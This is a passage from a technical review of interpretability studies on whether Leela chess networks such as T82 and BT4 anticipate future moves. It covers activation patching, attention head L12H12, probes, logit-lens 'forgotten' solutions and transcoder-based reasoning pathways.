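A test of whether a network anticipates moves must give it only the current position, preferably one where anticipation would help. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They discarded puzzles that a tiny Leela network with 390,000 parameters could solve, as well as puzzles that the much larger T82 could not solve. They also required the tiny network to predict the opponent's reply, so that the line was nearly forced and had a definite third move to look for. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%.

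This selection favours sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually capturing the piece that just moved there.

### The square where the rook will land

In the puzzle described earlier, White puts a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. For activation patching, Jenner and colleagues paired this position with one that differs at h6. That square lies between h4 and Black's king, so any piece there stops the mate. They found such alterations automatically by generating a few hundred small changes to the board for each puzzle, keeping those that ruined the best move in T82's evaluation, and choosing the one that changed the tiny network's output least.

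They then patched one square in one layer at a time. In the early layers, h6 matters most because the two inputs differ only there. In the late layers, g6 matters most because the policy uses the activations on that square to score the knight move. In the middle layers, h4 matters most, although the rook is still on d4.

The same sequence appears across the dataset. In layer 10, patching the square where the 3rd move will land lowers the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, lowers them by 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%. This comparison overstates the importance of the other squares, because it uses the largest of their 61 effects in each puzzle.

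The opponent's move shows no similar effect. Jenner and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that this move may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter.

### How the information gets from h4 to g6

For the coming rook move to affect the choice of the knight move, information about it has to travel from h4 to g6. Each layer of T82 has 24 attention heads, parallel units that pass information between squares. Each head assigns a weight to every pair of squares, 4,096 in all. When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one by one, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a much larger effect than any other.

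In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 weights is the one that carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. In the example, that is the weight from h4 to g6. Setting this weight to zero lowers the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and generally lowers them more than zeroing the other 4,095 weights together. The head is important in some positions, but in most puzzles the effect is smaller than 1.5, so the information probably has other routes too.

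Other heads seem to compute what a piece would do after it has moved. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 heads whose attention follows knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. If the 3rd move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of its destination square, except to the square the rook came from. The network could still represent the move, but had less access to its consequences. The intervention lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested, all of which had lines longer than three moves. Blocking heads for the wrong piece, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

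To check whether the activations identify the 3rd move, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe that scores each square y as

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_g6) + c

Here h_y is the activation on square y, h_g6 is the activation on the first move's destination (g6 in the example), U and V are learned matrices that reduce each activation to 32 numbers, and c is a learned constant. The probe predicts the square with the highest score. After layer 12, it finds the third move's destination in 92% of held-out puzzles. On a copy of the network with random weights, its accuracy is 15%, compared with 1.6% for picking a square at random. So board geometry helps a little, but most of the accuracy depends on what the network learned. The probe is given the first move's destination, and the test includes only puzzles that T82 solves.

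The three kinds of evidence fit together well, showing that the information is present, that it affects the output, and that there is a plausible route for it. They fit less well outside sacrifices. In the 17% of puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, most effects are weaker, and zeroing the single weight in L12H12 does less damage than zeroing all the others. The results also don't show how often T82 looks ahead in ordinary positions, which Jenner and colleagues deliberately filtered out.

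### Longer lines and alternative moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz sorted puzzles by where their moves land. The knight sacrifice has the pattern 112, because its first two moves land on one square and the third on another. Using the same retrained network as Jenner and colleagues, Cruz found that head L12H12 matters most in pattern 112. In patterns 122 and 123, no single head has a strong effect.

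Patching the destination of the 5th move also has a strong effect in pattern 11223, where the player offers two pieces in a row and the opponent takes both. It has hardly any effect in 11233, where the 5th move captures a piece that has just arrived. The same contrast appears for the 3rd move, which suggests that the network handles similar sequences similarly wherever they occur in a line. The head L12H12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate, and L12H17 matters more in other lines.

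Cruz found only weak evidence of look-ahead to the 7th move. The test used about 2,200 longer puzzles, selected with looser rules to get enough of them. Patching the 7th move's destination had a small effect, and a probe for it did only slightly better than a probe on a random network. Probes could also predict the opponent's moves, even though patching the squares for those moves had little effect. So the network contains information about the opponent's replies, but it's unclear how it uses that information.

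Cruz also looked for signs that the network considers more than one line. This required puzzles with two plausible first moves, each leading to a nearly forced continuation on different squares (lines A and B), and only 609 of about four million puzzles qualified. Patching the destination square of line B's third move often made the network more likely to choose line A, and vice versa.

This is good evidence that future moves on both lines matter, but weaker evidence that the network compares the lines. Move probabilities must add up to one, so lowering B's score raises A's probability even if A's own score stays the same. For example, if each move starts at 50% and patching lowers B's score by 1, A rises to 73%. L12H12 also appears to process the two lines separately. The lines may affect each other only at the output, where the policy turns all the scores into probabilities.

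### The pattern-matching objection

Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot settle whether the network is planning or doing "sophisticated pattern matching". T82 learned from a very large number of games, and a knight sacrifice that opens a file for a rook is a familiar motif. The network might have learned that this arrangement of pieces makes both g6 and h4 important, without working through the moves in between.

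The selection of puzzles only partly answers this objection. Discarding puzzles that a 390,000-parameter network can solve removes the easiest patterns, but T82 is nearly 300 times larger and can store far more. The dependence on puzzle type also fits the objection, since a general procedure for calculating moves should be less affected by whether two moves share a square.

The piece-movement heads are harder to explain this way. When the piece is a rook, blocking rook moves from its future square harms the choice of move much more than blocking bishop or knight moves from there. That looks like a calculation built from reusable parts, though a stored motif could use the same heads.

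The disagreement is partly about the definition of look-ahead. A memorized motif that includes the rook's arrival on h4 could still count as learned look-ahead in Jenner and colleagues' sense, if the network uses it to choose the knight move. The objection is stronger against the claim that T82 has a general method that would work in unfamiliar positions.

Cruz suggests testing such positions, or chess with slightly altered rules. In a few positions that Cruz built by hand, two different first moves each forced mate, a combination absent from the Lichess collection. T82 sometimes played neither, which is suggestive but doesn't prove that the network failed to find them.

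### Solutions that the last layers override

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek examined what T82 would play if its computation stopped early. They removed everything that the layers after a given point would add and passed the result to the policy output. This technique, called the logit lens, gives a complete set of move probabilities for each layer.

In one puzzle, Black wins by giving up a rook on g4. The move has a probability of 88% at layer 10 and 61% at layer 13, but only 12% in the final output, where a safer rook move has a higher probability. The 2026 revision of the paper reports 8,648 such "forgotten" puzzles, in which the right move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. About 87% involve a sacrifice, and in 68% the network plays a quiet move instead.

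With so many layers, an intermediate one could find the right move by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on these puzzles. Patching again singled out the 3rd move's destination square. A probe found that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles the network solved. Zeroing the single weight in L12H12 reduced the right move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of cases. Information about the future line was therefore still raising the probability of the right move, but not enough for the network to choose it.

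The override happens late, and in 63% of the forgotten puzzles the right move still ranks first after the last attention step. Only the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, displaces it. To find out why, the researchers used Stockfish's older hand-written measures of king safety and threats, and found that the later layers increasingly favoured moves that were safe by these measures. When they pushed the activations at layer 13 away from guarding against the opponent's threats, T82 solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

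This supports the paper's explanation that a learned preference for safety overrides the solution, but doesn't establish it for every puzzle. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same push led the model to solve 519 it had missed and miss 129 it had solved. With the push, the model also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the push does more than recover solutions found in earlier layers. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so making the model bolder should help with many of them even when no solution is being overridden. Random pushes helped much less, which at least rules out that any disturbance would work as well.

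Two further checks show how much worse the network does in a single pass than with search. When Sandmann and colleagues gave T82 the position after each move, its value output preferred the right move in 97% of forgotten puzzles. When they ran the search used to generate training games, an average of 93% of its visits went to the right move. Both procedures give the network future positions, so they provide the same kind of evidence as Poupart's, but they make clear that the training objective would have favoured the solution.

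The study also comes closest to replicating Jenner and colleagues' work. It uses the original T82 with its seven past boards, and the main results hold on 23,601 newly selected puzzles that the network solves, so the effects didn't come from the retraining that removed the board history. The forgetting appears in several other Leela networks, but the researchers ran the causal tests only on T82.

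Poupart also planned a reproduction. The draft post *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (2024) describes a plan to port the experiments to lczerolens, Poupart's software library for interpreting Leela, using the T82 network. It explains the methods and links to a draft notebook, but it reports no reproduction, and the sections for attention patterns, probing, patching and other models each read "Empty for now".

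### Tracing features through a whole network

Probes and patching require researchers to decide beforehand which squares or moves to look for. Like Poupart, Lin and colleagues used learned features instead, but they extracted them from single positions and from every layer of BT4. They used transcoders to approximate the feed-forward steps and a related method to approximate attention. Each attention feature carries one number between squares, which makes it possible to see where the information came from. Each method uses 16,384 features per layer, of which 30 are active on a given square.

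The researchers wrote a chess rule for each of 21 features and measured precision (how often the rule applies when the feature is active) and recall (how often the feature is active when the rule applies).

| Feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Squares a player's own knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
| Most likely destination of the next move | 99.2% | 78.7% |
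| Opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| A check that wins a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |

The features match simple facts well and tactical ones much less well. Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall to rules that are broader than the features. This is plausible because a network may have separate features for different kinds of mating threat. However, the 21 features are a tiny selection from about 490,000.

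The researchers connect features to a move by removing one feature at a time and recording how the move's probability and later features change. They call the features with the largest effects, together with the links between them, a reasoning pathway.

Their main example is a position where White can mate in one move with Qxh7+, the queen taking a pawn on h7. BT4 assigns this move a probability of only 28.8%, below the 35.8% it assigns to a pawn capture. One feature marks squares that Black's rook defends, and h7 isn't among them. Copying its activation onto h7, as if the rook did defend the pawn, lowered the probability of Qxh7+ to 9.3%. Removing a feature that detects White's own pawn on g2 raised the probability to 90.6%, almost the same as when the pawn is taken off the board. Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 gave too much weight to defence. That resembles the safety preference in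 T82, but it is one position in a different network, and a mate in one can't show whether the network anticipates later moves.

An example in the appendix does involve a later move. The winning moves are the same as in Jenner and colleagues' puzzle: a knight sacrifice on g6 and a rook mate on h4. In the pathway for the knight move, features for a rook attack are active on h4, and attention features in the last layer carry that information to g6. Other features indicate that Black's pawn on h7 can capture on g6. Patching suggested the same route in T82, and the features now give some indication of what the information means. But the appendix gives no effect sizes for these links, and Lin and colleagues didn't repeat the test over a large set of puzzles. The example illustrates look-ahead in BT4 well but provides only a little evidence of how common it is.

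Lin and colleagues come closest to Poupart's goal of explaining, in terms of features, why a network prefers one continuation to another.

| | Poupart | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Ten-layer convolutional network | BT4, a 15-layer transformer |
| Input to the network | Root and later positions, in separate passes | The present position |
| Features come from | Activations in one layer | Attention and feed-forward steps in all layers |
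| What is compared | Two continuations | Candidate moves in the same position |
| Check on meaning | Example boards | Example boards, ratings by players and rules for 21 features |
| Check on use | Removal from a reconstructed activation | Removal from the original activation |

Whether a feature is evidence of planning depends most on the input. In the position given to BT4, the rook hasn't moved yet, so a feature for its attack from h4 must concern a possible future. A rook feature in Poupart's later positions doesn't have to.

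Lin and colleagues' interventions are also easier to interpret than Poupart's ablation because they subtract a feature from the network's own activation, which avoids reconstruction error.

One advantage of Poupart's design is that its contrastive loss targets differences between lines across the whole dataset, whereas a reasoning pathway explains one move in one position and someone then has to interpret it. Lin and colleagues did compare many pathways, and found that the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves overlap by only 7% on average. Much of that separation may arise because the policy scores each move from its start and end squares. The overlap rises to 14% when both moves start from the same square.
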